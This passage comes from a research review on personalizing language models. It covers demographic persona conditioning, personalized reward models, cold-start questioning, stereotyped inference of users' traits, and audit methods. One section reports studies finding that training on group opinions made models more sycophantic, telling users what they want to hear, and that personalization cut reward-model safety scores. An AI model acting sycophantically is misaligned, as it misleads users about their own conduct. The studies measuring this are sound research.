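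A different approach is to train models to keep unusual traits. In *Faithful Persona Steering under Incongruity via Dual-Stream Refinement*, Chu, Pong and colleagues (2026) feed a person's background story into the model twice, as ordinary text and as a numerical summary of its meaning. Training then alternates between moving the model's internal representation of the persona toward the person's real answer and away from the other options, and teaching the model to express that answer in words. On American survey questions about seven topics, accuracy for one Llama model rose from 28.8% to 40.7%. Ordinary fine-tuning without these steps averaged about 28%, so the design appears to help.

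The gains were uneven. On politics, the Llama model rose from 13.8% to 48.4%, while on religion it fell from 19.2% to 18.5%. The starting scores were also low. Three different base models scored exactly 13.8% on politics and 24.5% on journalism, which suggests that they chose the same options for everybody.

Chu and colleagues' own figures don't support their claim that their method avoids the stereotyping seen in other methods. On a second dataset, of short invented personalities, their model's replies were more distinctive than those of a model with standard fine-tuning, but they also scored higher for exaggerated stereotypes (0.862 against 0.725). Replies that are more distinctive to a persona aren't necessarily more faithful to a person, just as distance from the centroid didn't measure faithfulness in the survey experiment.

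### The best case for describing groups

Group descriptions do best when the aim is to estimate what a population thinks. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, built a method for this that needs no survey answers for training. Given a question and a country, it works as follows:

1. A language model picks the attributes that matter for the question. Age and gender are always among them, and education, religion and ethnicity are optional.
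2. The system lists every combination of these attributes and estimates its share of the population from public statistics.
3. A language model removes combinations that it considers implausible.
4. For each remaining group, a language model writes a typical persona and then several different perspectives that people in the group might hold.
5. A language model predicts how likely each perspective is to lead to each answer. The system averages these predictions within each group and then across groups.

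Wu and colleagues tested the method on 28,763 question-country pairs, using four language models. They measured error as the Jensen-Shannon distance between the predicted and real distributions of answers, which is zero when the two are identical. The method's error was 8.4% to 26.4% lower than that of an earlier method that assigns one distribution of answers to each of several broad communities. Another method, trained on real survey answers, had lower error than Wu and colleagues' method with one language model and higher error with the other three.

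The researchers then removed parts of the method to see which mattered. On the full set of questions, generating only one perspective per group hurt the estimates most with all four models. On a subset about health and the environment, using the same attributes for every question hurt them most. Removing demographics while still generating varied perspectives usually made the estimates worse too, though not with one model on the health questions. Demographic labels therefore usually help, but limiting each group to one perspective can hurt the estimates more than leaving the labels out.

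Unlike most of the studies so far, this one compared model output for intersectional groups with real people's answers. The researchers used individual survey records to work out how people with each combination of attributes had answered, which was possible for 79% of the groups. For one of the four language models, generating several perspectives per group cut the error for these intersections from 0.381 to 0.267. Many of the intersections probably contain only a few respondents in each country, so the real figures for those groups are uncertain too.

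In averages across groups, giving every group equal weight worked slightly better overall than weighting groups by population. With Qwen3-14B, for example, the error was 0.276 with equal weights and 0.284 with population weights. If the predictions and the population shares were both right, population weights would reproduce the country's opinions exactly, so at least one must be wrong. Predictions tended to be worse for groups with larger weights, but the researchers could not say why. The population shares are also rough because the method multiplies separate statistics. If half of a country belongs to an ethnic group and half follows a religion, the method assigns 25% to the overlap, even if the true figure is 50% or close to zero. The paper warns against treating equal weights as a general rule of fairness.

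The third step creates its own risk of intersectional erasure. As the paper acknowledges, a language model that removes "implausible" combinations can remove real minorities. The system then generates no views for those people, so no choice of weights can include them.

The method's success doesn't transfer easily to a personal assistant, because an assistant usually has to write one reply, and a group's percentages don't show which view the user holds.

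### Side effects on unrelated requests

Training a model on a group's opinions can change its behaviour on subjects unrelated to the group. Zhao and colleagues measured whether their group labels and training affected sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They compared 156 versions of four base models, each made with the label alone or with one of two training methods.

Naming the group had little effect on its own. On questions where groups differ in their most common answer, the unadapted models chose a given group's answer 29.1% of the time, and adding a line that named the group raised this to 30.2%. The more effective training method raised it to 40.6%.

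Groups didn't benefit equally from the same amount of training. The unadapted models matched Democrats better than Republicans, and training roughly doubled that gap. They also matched men better than women at first, but the match for women improved about three times as much and ended up closer than the match for men. These comparisons don't by themselves show unfairness, because some groups agree more among themselves or start further from the model's original answers.

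To measure side effects, the researchers used requests that gave no clue to the user's group. In some, people asked in online posts whether they had behaved badly, and readers had already judged that they had. In others, a user stated a false belief or challenged a correct answer. With the more effective training method, models trained on Democrats' answers became more approving of the people who had posted in three of the four base models. Those trained on Republicans' answers became less approving in all four. But the Democrat versions also gave up fewer correct answers when a user challenged them, so the training had made them more sycophantic in one respect and less in another.

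An overall sycophancy score would hide much of this, because the changes partly cancel out. Of the 52 versions trained with this method, nine would have looked unchanged on average even though at least one measure had moved by more than a standard deviation. Zhao and colleagues caution that some of the change may not be flattery, because a model trained on a group's views about family duty may judge a family quarrel differently. They also trained each version only once, so random variation in training could account for some of the differences between groups.

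Either explanation raises the same practical concern for users. Someone who wants an assistant to reflect Democratic views on policy has not asked it to judge her more sympathetically in a quarrel with her sister.

### Why two labels do not add up

Each of those versions was trained on one attribute, so the results can't predict what a model would do with two at once. Sainath (2026), in *Convergent Demographic Utility Hierarchies*, measured what happens when labels combine. The study gave three small models choices between the same benefit for two groups, such as better healthcare for Asian women or for men. The 15 groups covered two genders, four races, the eight combinations of race and gender, and "people in general". From the choices, Sainath estimated a score $\mu$ for how strongly each model favours a group. If the effects of race $r$ and gender $g$ simply added up, the quantity

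$$
\varepsilon = \mu(g \cap r) - \big[\mu(g) + \mu(r) - \mu(\text{people in general})\big]
$$

would be zero. It was positive in all 24 cases, eight combinations in each of three models. The table compares the sums with the measured scores for one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, where "people in general" score zero.

| Group | Score for race plus score for gender | Measured score |
|---|---|---|
| White men | −5.23 | −3.48 |
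| White women | −3.04 | −2.13 |
| Black men | −2.25 | −0.13 |
| Black women | −0.06 | +0.63 |

All three models put White men at the bottom and Black women at or near the top. Measuring race and gender separately and adding the results gives the same order but overstates the gap between the extremes by 26% to 40%, depending on the model. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the sums give a gap of 5.17, while the actual gap is 4.11.

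The choice of "people in general" for comparison may partly explain why every case was positive. Most named groups scored below it, and adding two labels counts that drop twice. The overstated gap has a different source, because the comparison group cancels out when one combination is subtracted from another. Gender mattered less to Qwen-2.5-7B's choices once the prompt also named a race. The gap between "women" and "men" was 2.19, but between women and men of the same race it was only 0.76 to 1.35.

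The choices were artificial and the models were small, and a preference about who should receive a benefit doesn't show how a model would answer a question from a member of that group. The figures for Black men still show what separate measurements can miss. Adding the two scores would suggest that the model disfavours Black men about as much as it does White women, but it rates Black men almost the same as people in general.

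## Experiments that train a model on each user's own choices

Individual personalization needs no demographic label because it learns from the user's own choices. But one person rarely makes enough choices to train a reward model, so most methods also learn from other people's choices. The way they use those choices affects how well they serve someone with unusual preferences.

### Four ways to use other people's choices

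The simplest design starts from a shared language model and trains a separate reward model for each user on that user's choices alone. With enough data, this design could fit any user, but it can't produce a model for a new user who hasn't made any choices yet.

A second design trains one reward model for everybody and gives each user an embedding, a short list of numbers that training adjusts along with the rest of the model. The model reads the embedding together with the request and the answer. Suppose user $u$ preferred answer $y^+$ to answer $y^-$ on request $x$. A common version of this design minimizes the average of

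$$
-\big[\alpha \log \Pr(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, u) + (1-\alpha)\log \Pr(y^+ \succ y^- \mid x, u_0)\big],
$$

where $u_0$ is a generic user. The first term trains the model to predict the choice when it knows who made it, and the second trains it to predict the same choice when it doesn't. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance. Everybody's choices shape how the model reads an answer, and the embedding records how this user differs. A newcomer could start as $u_0$, in which case the pooled preferences are the prior.

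A latent-variable model computes the user's numbers from a set of her choices instead of storing them under her name. The part that computes them, the encoder, learns from all users how to turn choices into numbers, so it can handle a newcomer's first few choices without further training. Another part of the model uses the numbers to score new answers.

Meta-learning trains a model to generalize from a few examples. In each exercise, the model sees several of one user's choices and predicts another. After many exercises with different users, it has learned what a few choices usually indicate about a person's other choices. Group Preference Optimization (GPO) is a meta-learning method designed to predict the preferences of groups, but it can take one person's choices as input. Like the encoder, it interprets a new user's choices in whatever way worked for earlier users.

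### A user who usually disagrees with the majority

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on three datasets. The methods included all four designs, as well as an ordinary pooled reward model, a model given the user's ID in its prompt, and a language model given the user's three most relevant past choices.

| Dataset | Users | Answer pairs on which at least one user disagrees | How often a majority vote matches each user |
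|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6 invented personas | 100% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 human annotators | 49% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 simulated users | 87% | 33–93% |

One user in Personal-LLM agrees with the majority vote only 33% of the time, so a pooled model that learned the majority's choices perfectly would predict this user's choices less accurately than random guessing. In practice, the pooled model did fail this user. The separate reward model preserved the user's preferences, and the shared model with embeddings partly preserved them.

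Yet the shared model had the best average accuracy on all three datasets, up to 6% above the separate models. A developer who compared only averages would choose it and might not notice that it served the dissenting user less well.

This dissenting user is one of eight existing reward models that Personal-LLM uses in place of people, and its scores often conflict with those of the other seven. Its choices are perfectly consistent, whereas Dong and colleagues doubt that the consistency of human choices exceeds 0.9. If they are right, personalization could gain little on TL;DR, the only dataset with human judgments, because a majority vote already matched every annotator at least 81% of the time. All the methods except the one that retrieved past choices performed about equally there, so the large differences between methods, which reached 36% when users strongly disagreed, come from simulated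 users. TL;DR also consists of judgments about summaries of Reddit posts, and the researchers kept only the five people who had made the most judgments.

P-SOUPS comes closest to testing intersections, but it combines tastes rather than demographic groups. Each persona has one of two opposite preferences on each of three dimensions: expertise, informativeness and style. GPO and the model that read a user ID failed to learn these preferences, and more training data didn't help. But no persona is much rarer than the others, and a majority vote is close to chance for all of them. The dataset can therefore show that a method can't represent combinations of tastes, but not that it neglects uncommon ones.

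### Thirty choices from a newcomer

Dong and colleagues also tested the methods with only 30, 100 or 300 choices from each new user in Personal-LLM. GPO was nearly as accurate as separate reward models trained on the complete data, about 100,000 examples. Assigning each new user the reward model of the most similar existing user was only slightly better than using the pooled model.

GPO's result suggests that a cold start can be short for some users, though perhaps not for those with unusual preferences. In their overall comparison, Dong and colleagues credit no design with both adapting to newcomers and being fair to minority users. They credit GPO and the latent-variable model only with adapting, and the separate and shared models only with fairness. This makes sense if a method can learn quickly only by assuming that newcomers resemble the people it learned from.

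### Losses on safety and reasoning

Personalization also damaged abilities that no user had asked to change. Dong and colleagues took a reward model already trained for safety and reasoning and trained it further on individual users' choices. They then tested it on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The model predicted users' preferences better on Personal-LLM and P-SOUPS, but its safety and reasoning scores fell by up to 20%. On TL;DR, its predictions and its safety and reasoning scores changed little.

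The P-SOUPS personas differ over expertise, informativeness and style, so the loss of safety there can't reflect a wish for unsafe answers. Adjusting the model's weights to fit these tastes probably disturbed what it had learned about safety. Any further training on a narrow set of choices can do this, so personalization may not be the only cause. However, training on judgments about Reddit summaries, which are also narrow, did no such harm. The size of the loss may depend on how much training on a user's choices changes the original model. If so, users with unusual preferences would be at greater risk of this loss.

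These tests scored reward models, not the replies of a chatbot trained with them. A developer could also use a separate safety model shared by all users, so the 20% loss is a risk of this training method rather than an inevitable result of personalization.

### Why common preferences dominate, and a correction

In their paper on the training method PAFO, Zhao and colleagues explain why a personalized reward model can still favour the majority. Training reduces the average error over all recorded choices. Common preferences appear in more of those choices and point in a more consistent direction, so they influence the weights that all users share more strongly. The model can treat a user differently because it knows who she is, but doing so barely reduces the average error if few people share her preferences.

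They tested this on two sets of simulated users. For the first, they made 100 users from the scores of ten reward models in Personal-LLM. They calculated each user's support rate, the average share of the other users who would make the same choices, and called the 15 users with the lowest rates the minority. The second set uses DSP, a dataset of answers in different styles. Of its 500 users, 60% prefer an academic style, 25% prefer a business style, and 5% prefer each of three other styles.

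PAFO tries to help the minority without harming the majority:

1. It trains a shared model with user embeddings on everybody's choices.
2. It continues training a copy of that model on the choices of each minority group alone, which produces a specialist for the group.
3. It starts a final model from one of the specialists and trains it on everybody. For each pair of answers, the final model learns from the user's actual choice and also from the score difference that the specialist for the user's group assigns. The model from the first step acts as the majority's specialist.

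The system needs to know who belongs to which group only during training. The table shows the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model, no personalization | 56.7 | 87.9 | 31.5 | 78.8 |
| GPO | 34.0 | 88.8 | 33.7 | 78.2 |
| Latent-variable model | 50.3 | 86.7 | 30.9 | 77.2 |
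| Shared model with embeddings | 70.3 | 89.3 | 69.7 | 78.4 |
| The same, with extra weight on minority choices | 73.3 | 90.1 | 72.7 | 76.4 |
| PAFO | 75.0 | 91.1 | 74.5 | 78.7 |
| Minority specialist alone | 86.7 | 74.5 | 82.7 | 49.4 |

GPO and the latent-variable model served the minority worse on Personal-LLM than a model with no personalization did. The shared model with embeddings served the minority much better on both datasets. Personalization can therefore reduce or worsen the neglect of rare preferences, depending on its design.

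PAFO raised minority accuracy by nearly 5 points over the shared model without lowering majority accuracy. It achieved 29% of the specialists' gain on Personal-LLM and 37% on DSP, although a specialist has the easier task of serving only minority users.

The Personal-LLM gain is also statistically uncertain because it is based on only 300 test choices, 20 from each of 15 minority users. PAFO got 14 more of these right than the shared model did, and only five more than the simpler method of giving minority choices extra weight. The DSP figures are more reliable because they are based on 1,500 minority choices.

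Zhao and colleagues call the result a Pareto improvement, but they checked this only for group averages, so their finding doesn't confirm Gârbacea's stronger claim about every individual.

The minority would also be harder to identify among real users. Zhao and colleagues could calculate exactly how each simulated user would judge every other user's pairs. A company would have to estimate this from incomplete records and would know least about users who had made the fewest choices.

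The minority tastes in DSP are also mild. In one example, a user who likes literary answers prefers job-hunting advice in verse. The shared model scored the verse 3.77 points below a plainer answer, which implies a 2% chance that the user would choose it under the Bradley-Terry formula. PAFO scored the verse 0.66 points above the plainer answer, which implies a 66% chance. Missing this preference is a failure of personalization, but it is much less serious than the harms that made intersectional erasure a concern.

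### Whether user prototypes are groups under another name

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence from real people, using a reward model that writes out its reasoning. The model reads some of a user's past choices, describes what the user seems to want in the present situation, turns the description into weighted criteria and scores each answer against them. The researchers tested it on a subset of PRISM that earlier researchers had selected as difficult and suited to personalization.

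The system also groups similar descriptions into 50 clusters, which the paper calls user prototypes. It converts each description into a list of numbers and places 50 centres so that descriptions lie as close as possible to their nearest centre. Further training adjusts the centres to help predict choices. For a new request, the system finds the user's nearest prototype, picks the most similar users within it, and scores the answers as they would. It adds the average of these scores to the average score based on the user's own record.

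| Basis of the score, for models with 8 billion weights | Accuracy on PRISM |
|---|---|
| One fine-tuned reward model for everybody | 63.27% |
| The user's own record, scored once | 65.32% |
| The user's own record, scored 32 times | 67.65% |
| Own record scored 16 times, plus 8 similar users | 68.06% |
| Own record scored 16 times, plus 16 similar users | 64.61% |
| 8 similar users only | 57.65% |

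Personalization improved on a single model for everybody by about 2 points, or nearly 5 with repeated scoring. Other personalized designs did worse than the single model, with GPO reaching 57.29% and the latent-variable model 58.25%. Personalization helped much less than it did for simulated users, as one would expect if real people are less consistent and disagree less sharply.

Zhang and colleagues also compared group information with individual evidence in the same test. An untrained language model judged 52.04% of pairs correctly with no information about the user, 52.96% with demographic facts and 56.24% with the user's past choices, which agrees with the survey evidence.

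Unlike demographic groups, prototypes come from what people chose and describe a person in a situation. The same user can therefore belong to one prototype when asking about politics and another when asking for a recipe. This suits Gasdaglis and Madva's imagined Reema, whose interests change with her circumstances.

In other respects, prototypes are groups. The method places its centres where descriptions are common, and it assigns someone with a rare combination of wishes to the nearest centre, even if that centre is far away. It then gives the scores from similar users the same weight as the scores from her own record, however many choices she has made. Under the shrinkage formula, her own record would gain weight as she made more choices.

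A model based only on eight similar users predicted a person's choices less well than one trained on everybody, although the two models also differ in other ways. Adding eight similar users to the person's own record was about as good as scoring that record more often, since the difference between 68.06% and 67.65% is within the margin of error. Adding 16 made the predictions worse, probably because the extra users were less similar. Accuracy rose with the number of prototypes up to 50 but was slightly lower at 100, so dividing users more finely stopped helping well before each cluster held one person.

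To check whether the system neglected small clusters, Zhang and colleagues calculated its accuracy for each prototype. The average over prototypes, which counts large and small ones equally, was 65.21%, almost the same as the 65.32% over all samples, so small prototypes did about as well on average as large ones. Accuracy for single prototypes ranged from 58.06% to 75.08%. This range may be mostly noise, because half the prototypes had 105 samples or fewer, and with 105 samples chance alone would typically move accuracy by nearly 5 points. The smallest prototype had 18 samples, too few to tell whether the system served its members well.

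Averages by prototype also hide people who fit their prototype badly, just as the averages for P and Q hid the people in both groups.

### The first questions to a newcomer

A system can shorten the cold start by asking a newcomer what she wants. CAPE, a questioning method from Bose and colleagues, uses the correlations between preferences described earlier. For each of 15 criteria, such as formal definitions, humour or real-world examples, a regression trained on other people's profiles predicts a person's preference from her answers on the other criteria. CAPE asks the newcomer about one criterion, updates its predictions for the rest, and chooses the next question by how uncertain the predictions still are or how much information the answer is likely to add. After five questions it predicts her whole profile, and a language model writes an answer to fit.

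In one example, two users want to know why someone might walk to work instead of driving. CAPE asks both whether they want a conversational tone. The first user strongly does, so CAPE asks her about humour next, while the second strongly doesn't, so it asks him about formal definitions. CAPE finds all three of each user's preferences. A language model trained by trial and error to question users asks both the same five questions, and finds one of the first user's preferences and none of the second's.

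Bose and colleagues scored answers on a scale where 0 is a generic answer and 100 is an answer written with full knowledge of the user's preferences. CAPE scored 77 to 87 on four sets of questions. Assuming that everyone had the population's average preferences, without asking them anything, scored 72 to 82. Asking each user five questions therefore added 4 to 6 points, which left most of the gap to 100. The gain came mainly from the learned correlations. Without them, performance barely rose above the population average, while asking about criteria in random order reduced performance by about as much as asking one fewer question.

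A user who dislikes a conversational tone but enjoys dry humour in formal prose might fare worse, because her first answer would lower CAPE's estimate that she wants humour. Bose and colleagues caution that the learned correlations may also carry social biases.

Their experiments don't show how common this is. All the users were simulated, 50 for each problem, and the researchers removed any criterion that fewer than three of them cared about. This gave them enough data to estimate the correlations, but it also excluded the rarest criteria from the test. The main results are averages over everyone who remained.

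None of these experiments establishes how many questions an atypical user needs, but a rough calculation is possible. Bose and colleagues' users typically care about two to four criteria. If someone cares about three of the 15 criteria, and the correlations don't help find them, five questions in random order will find one on average, and finding all three will take an average of 12. Noisy answers would increase these numbers. With the noise assumed in the earlier shrinkage example, it takes four observations to reduce the average error in estimating a taste to half a unit for a user one unit from the prior's mean, and 20 for a user three units away. A limit of five questions may therefore be enough for a typical newcomer but far too low for an unusual one.

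### A first guess from a language model

CAPE needs other people's profiles, which a new product lacks. Agentic-Priors, the method of Arcanjo and colleagues, instead uses a language model's estimates and converts them into the weights of the choice formula. If the estimate is that a Swiss traveller would pay 30 francs to save an hour, the system treats an extra minute of travel as equivalent to an extra half franc in cost.

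Before any choices were observed, this prior was 5 to 40 percentage points more accurate than an uninformed one across seven datasets. The largest gain, on a dataset of trips in London, is partly an artefact, because the uninformed prior was right only 21.6% of the time there, while random guessing would score 25%. On three datasets, including the London one, a single observed choice closed the gap in accuracy.

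Arcanjo and colleagues also worked out how many people a developer would have to survey to get a prior as good as the language model's. By log-loss, which penalizes confident mistakes, the developer would need roughly 6 to 40 people, depending on the dataset. By accuracy, the developer would need about six at most, except for beer choices, which would take about 65. A small survey would therefore usually do better than the language model. But a survey of 40 people has about a one-in-three chance of including anyone from an intersection that makes up 1% of the population. A language model's prior might contain information about such people that the survey missed, or might only reflect a stereotype of them. The researchers averaged their results over 100 test users per dataset, so this remains untested.

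Describing the user to the language model had mixed effects. It raised accuracy by 15 points for the London trips and by about 7 points for both Swiss journeys and beer, but lowered it by 3 points for credit cards. The credit card dataset described customers only by age, gender and income. The London descriptions also mentioned driving licences, household cars and travel passes, which directly affect how people travel. This suggests that facts about a user's circumstances help more than demographics alone, although detailed profiles of car buyers gave no clear benefit.

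The language model also gave far too narrow a range when the researchers asked it for plausible values of each quantity. With these ranges, the system's predictions hardly improved as it received more of the Swiss travellers' choices. The researchers had to widen the ranges about 16-fold before the system learned as fast as it did with a fixed, broad prior. The original ranges in effect treated travellers as much more alike than they are. This would harm atypical users most, because the system would give too little weight to the choices that set them apart. Arcanjo and colleagues avoided this problem by setting the spread themselves.

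### Minorities of taste and demographic intersections

The experiments that look at minorities generally define them by their choices. Dong and colleagues' dissenter is a reward model with no age, race or gender. PAFO's minorities are simulated users with rare tastes. PRISM contains demographic information about real people, but Zhang and colleagues reported accuracy by prototype rather than by demographic group.

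A preference minority can overlap only partly with an intersection. In the P-and-Q example, 16 of the 90 people want Y, and only eight of them belong to both groups. A personalized model that gave the right answer to 12 of the 16 would have a minority accuracy of 75%, the same as PAFO's on Personal-LLM. Those 12 could include all eight people outside the intersection and only four of the eight inside it.

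That would not happen if each person's own choices were enough, since nothing about a separate reward model would make it treat the two sets of eight differently. It could happen during a cold start if belonging to both P and Q leads people to combine preferences in ways that are rare among other people.

A direct test would leave the members of an intersection out of the training data, then give the system their choices one at a time and record how quickly its predictions improved. Researchers could compare the results with those for other new users and with those of a system given only each person's group. PRISM has the necessary kinds of data but, like the surveys, includes too few people from small intersections, so a convincing test would have to recruit them deliberately.

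## Audits of what models infer and remember about users

The experiments so far gave a system either a description of the user's group or a record of her choices. A chatbot with neither may still adapt its answers to unstated traits it infers from a name, a way of writing or a favourite dish. This is called implicit personalization. If the inferences follow stereotypes, the chatbot still conditions on groups without being given demographic data, and it will tend to misjudge people whose interests are unusual for their group.

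Older bias tests mostly miss differences in how a model treats its users, because they examine how it describes or ranks other people, such as job applicants. A model could rank applicants fairly and still give some users vaguer career advice than others. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the older tests with first-person audits, which keep the request the same and vary cues about who is asking.

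### Stereotyped interests

In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) built 14,000 artificial conversations to test whether a model can infer a user's group from their interests alone. In each conversation, the user gives an introduction that either states one trait, such as being 16 years old, or reveals nothing. The user then makes six requests based on templates, such as asking where to get beer or what to try besides miso soup. The items mentioned in the requests are either neutral, such as bread, or stereotypically associated with one group. The researchers took most of the stereotypes from social science articles. The study covered 13 groups defined by age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, and tested three small open models.

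To see what a model represented about the user, the researchers added a sentence beginning "I think the race of this user is" and recorded the model's internal state. They then used a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the user's group from that state. They had trained the probe only on introductions, including some that revealed nothing and were labeled "no information". So if the probe predicts "Asian" after a conversation about miso soup, the model's state resembles its state after a user says she is Asian.

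For one of the models, Gemma, the probe classified the user as Asian after 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian items and 7.4% of neutral ones. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. Asking the models directly would have missed this, because when the user asked what her race or gender was, the models named the stereotyped group at most 2% of the time. Indirect requests revealed more. After a conversation with stereotypically Asian items, the user asked Llama for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", and it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

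A probe shows that a model's state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Miso soup and the word "Asian" are associated in ordinary text, so the probe may partly detect that association rather than a guess about the user. The K-pop story is stronger evidence of such a guess, although a request for a story about "my culture" almost requires the model to guess.

In other conversations, users stated one identity and then asked about interests stereotypical of another, such as a man asking about clothing design, much like the incongruous personas in the earlier experiments. Stating an identity generally weakened the effect of the stereotypes but did not always override it. For non-binary users, white users, and users with stereotypically Asian or Hispanic interests, the probe of Gemma predicted the stereotyped group in 56% to 74% of conversations and the stated group in 24% to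 39%. For Llama, the probe predicted the wrong gender up to 38.6% of the time. Gemma also mentioned the stereotyped gender more often in its answers to indirect questions, by 8 to 26 percentage points.

Neplenbroek and colleagues then tried a correction called steering, which adds a multiple of the probe's weights for one group to the model's internal state. This worked when they steered toward the group a user had stated. By the end of the conversation, the models rated that group as the most likely in more than 77% of cases, and for many groups in all cases. When the researchers steered too strongly, the models answered with only the group's name. For users who had not stated a group, they steered toward "no information", but the models then generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often when answering indirect questions.

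Steering could therefore replace a wrong label with the right one, but it couldn't remove the label. This helps the man who likes clothing design if he wants the chatbot to remember that he is a man, but not if he wants advice that doesn't depend on his gender.

### Topics that stand in for groups

Few real users raise six stereotypes of the same group in a row. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026) examined how models answered high-stakes questions after an earlier conversation and found less cause for concern. Statistically significant differences between demographic groups were common but limited in size, and most came from the topic of the earlier conversation. Both direct questions and probes showed that the models struggled to infer users' traits.

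This finding makes it less likely that chatbots routinely build a stereotyped picture of each user, but the group differences can still do harm. If women and men tend to discuss different topics, an effect of topic will affect them unequally. Topic then stands in for gender, just as asking for sources stood in for membership of group R in the earlier example. The finding does change the remedy, because removing an inferred gender from the model's state won't help if the model was responding to the topic.

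### Names, labels and chat histories

An audit has to signal the user's group, and two studies from 2026 show that the choice of signal can change the result. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues across seven models. Four of the cues were a name or an explicit statement, placed either in the user's message or in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the conversation. The other two were chat histories written by people and chat histories written by a language model. The questions included medical, legal and salary advice, and disputes in which someone had asked an online forum whether they were at fault.

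Eight tasks and three traits (age, gender and race) gave 24 combinations in which each cue could produce a significant difference between groups. Explicit statements in the user's message did so in 20, human chat histories in nine, and names in the system prompt in one. Another cue produced exactly the same differences as the human histories in only two of those nine cases. On two tasks, the order of the Black and White personas reversed depending on whether the model saw a chat history or an explicit statement.

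Weeber and colleagues conclude that testing with very explicit cues may overestimate how much models personalize in practice. For instance, models recommended salaries up to $5,000 higher to older users, and advised them to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often, but only when the prompt stated their age. They suggest that a model may treat such a statement as a request to take age into account.

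The count of nine for human histories is uncertain. Each persona had only five conversations, the researchers didn't control the topics, and the statistical test pooled all the answers that followed. A significant difference could therefore come from what five particular people happened to discuss.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) used 14.8 million prompts asking for medical, salary or legal advice. They signalled that the user was Black or White, and male or female, through names, chat histories or explicit labels. They also signalled race through dialect, by rewriting the request in African American Vernacular English. They then asked each model to guess the user's race. The table shows how often two of the three models guessed "Black" when the cue was meant to signal a Black user.

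| Cue | Llama-3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% |
| First name, depending on the list of names | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Chat history | below 2% | below 2% |

Without any cue, GPT-5.2 usually answered "unknown", while Llama and the third model, OLMo, guessed "White" for nearly every prompt. Models may therefore assume a race for a user who gives no sign of hers, at least when a researcher asks them to guess.

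A model can also treat people differently without guessing their race. OLMo never guessed "Black" from dialect, yet its answers differed more between dialect and standard English than the other models' answers did. Outcomes for dialect ranged from 8% below to 8% above those for standard English, depending on the task. Dialect changes the wording of the prompt, and a prompt's reading level predicted the answers in every combination of task and model. An audit that only checked whether OLMo had inferred the user's race would have missed these differences.

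Weeber and colleagues report correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, while Tonneau and colleagues report an average of about 0.66 for the same racial group under different types of cue, probably mainly because the two studies correlated different things. Weeber and colleagues compared the answers themselves, which depend mostly on the question. Tonneau and colleagues first subtracted each model's answer to the same prompt without a cue, so their figure measures only the change the cue caused. On that measure, the type of cue mattered more than the race it signalled, since the correlation between Black and White users signalled by the same type of cue was 0.98.

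### Confidence in earlier audits

Tonneau and colleagues calculated how often an audit using a single cue would find a difference in the opposite direction from most cues for the same task and model. This happened in 32.4% of cases for race and 22.6% for gender. The majority of cues can also be wrong, so these figures are not error rates for past audits. Names and chat histories also usually produced differences close to zero, where a tiny change can reverse the direction.

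Audits that state the user's group, including the profile experiments described earlier, measure how a model responds when told that group. Their results apply to people who describe themselves to a chatbot or whose stored memories contain a description, but they probably exaggerate what happens to someone who reveals only her first name. Audits that use names and find little disparity may miss disparities that exist, because names rarely led the models to guess that a user was Black, and dialect could change the answers when names did not.

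### Models that hear the user's voice

Speech gives a model cues about age and gender that a written request lacks. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models that accept speech. It counted a response as stereotyping if the model relied on the speaker's age or gender without being asked, and as personalization if the model did so on request.

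To test stereotyping, the researchers had each model choose between a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of what the speaker had said, so an unbiased model would choose each about half the time. To test gender personalization, they told the model to answer according to the speaker's voice and gave it options that differed only in a gender marker, as in a men's razor or a women's razor.

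Models that stereotyped less by gender also tended to personalize less. The pattern for age was similar but weaker. This may be because many of the models that seemed fair barely used the speaker's voice. To check this, the researchers also gave the models the speaker's age group in text. The table shows the results for elderly speakers in four of the models.

| Model | Recognized the speaker as elderly | Stereotypical choices, voice only | Stereotypical choices, age group also stated |
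|---|---|---|---|
| MOSS-Audio | 96.3% | 60.4% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88.1% | 53.1% | 85.3% |
| Voxtral | 13.4% | 48.8% | 75.7% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0% | 44.3% | 54.2% |

Voxtral looked balanced partly because it rarely recognized elderly speakers. Qwen3-Omni usually recognized them but used that information only once it appeared in text. Only Audio Flamingo 3 stayed close to an even split.

The models also personalized poorly from voice alone. On health questions, they chose the right option for 82.6% of women but only 31.9% of men. Given just a transcript, they chose the women's option 77.9% of the time, so the voice added little. Once the prompt stated the speaker's gender, all the models did well.

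Ambilduke and colleagues use "personalization" to mean adapting to the speaker's gender or age, which is a form of group conditioning. The trade-off they found suggests that better recognition of a user's group will increase stereotyping unless developers also train models to recognize when that group is relevant. Because the trade-off concerns group conditioning, it doesn't show that a system must stereotype people to learn what each of them likes. The voices were synthetic, and eight models are too few to establish a general law.

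### What ChatGPT stored about its users

An inference in one conversation matters more if the system keeps it. Several assistants, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, now carry information in memory from one conversation to the next. Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, examined what ChatGPT had stored about real people. European data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them. Eighty regular users, recruited through a site for paid research participants, obtained their ChatGPT records under this law and donated them to the researchers. The records contained 2,050 memories from 65 of the users.

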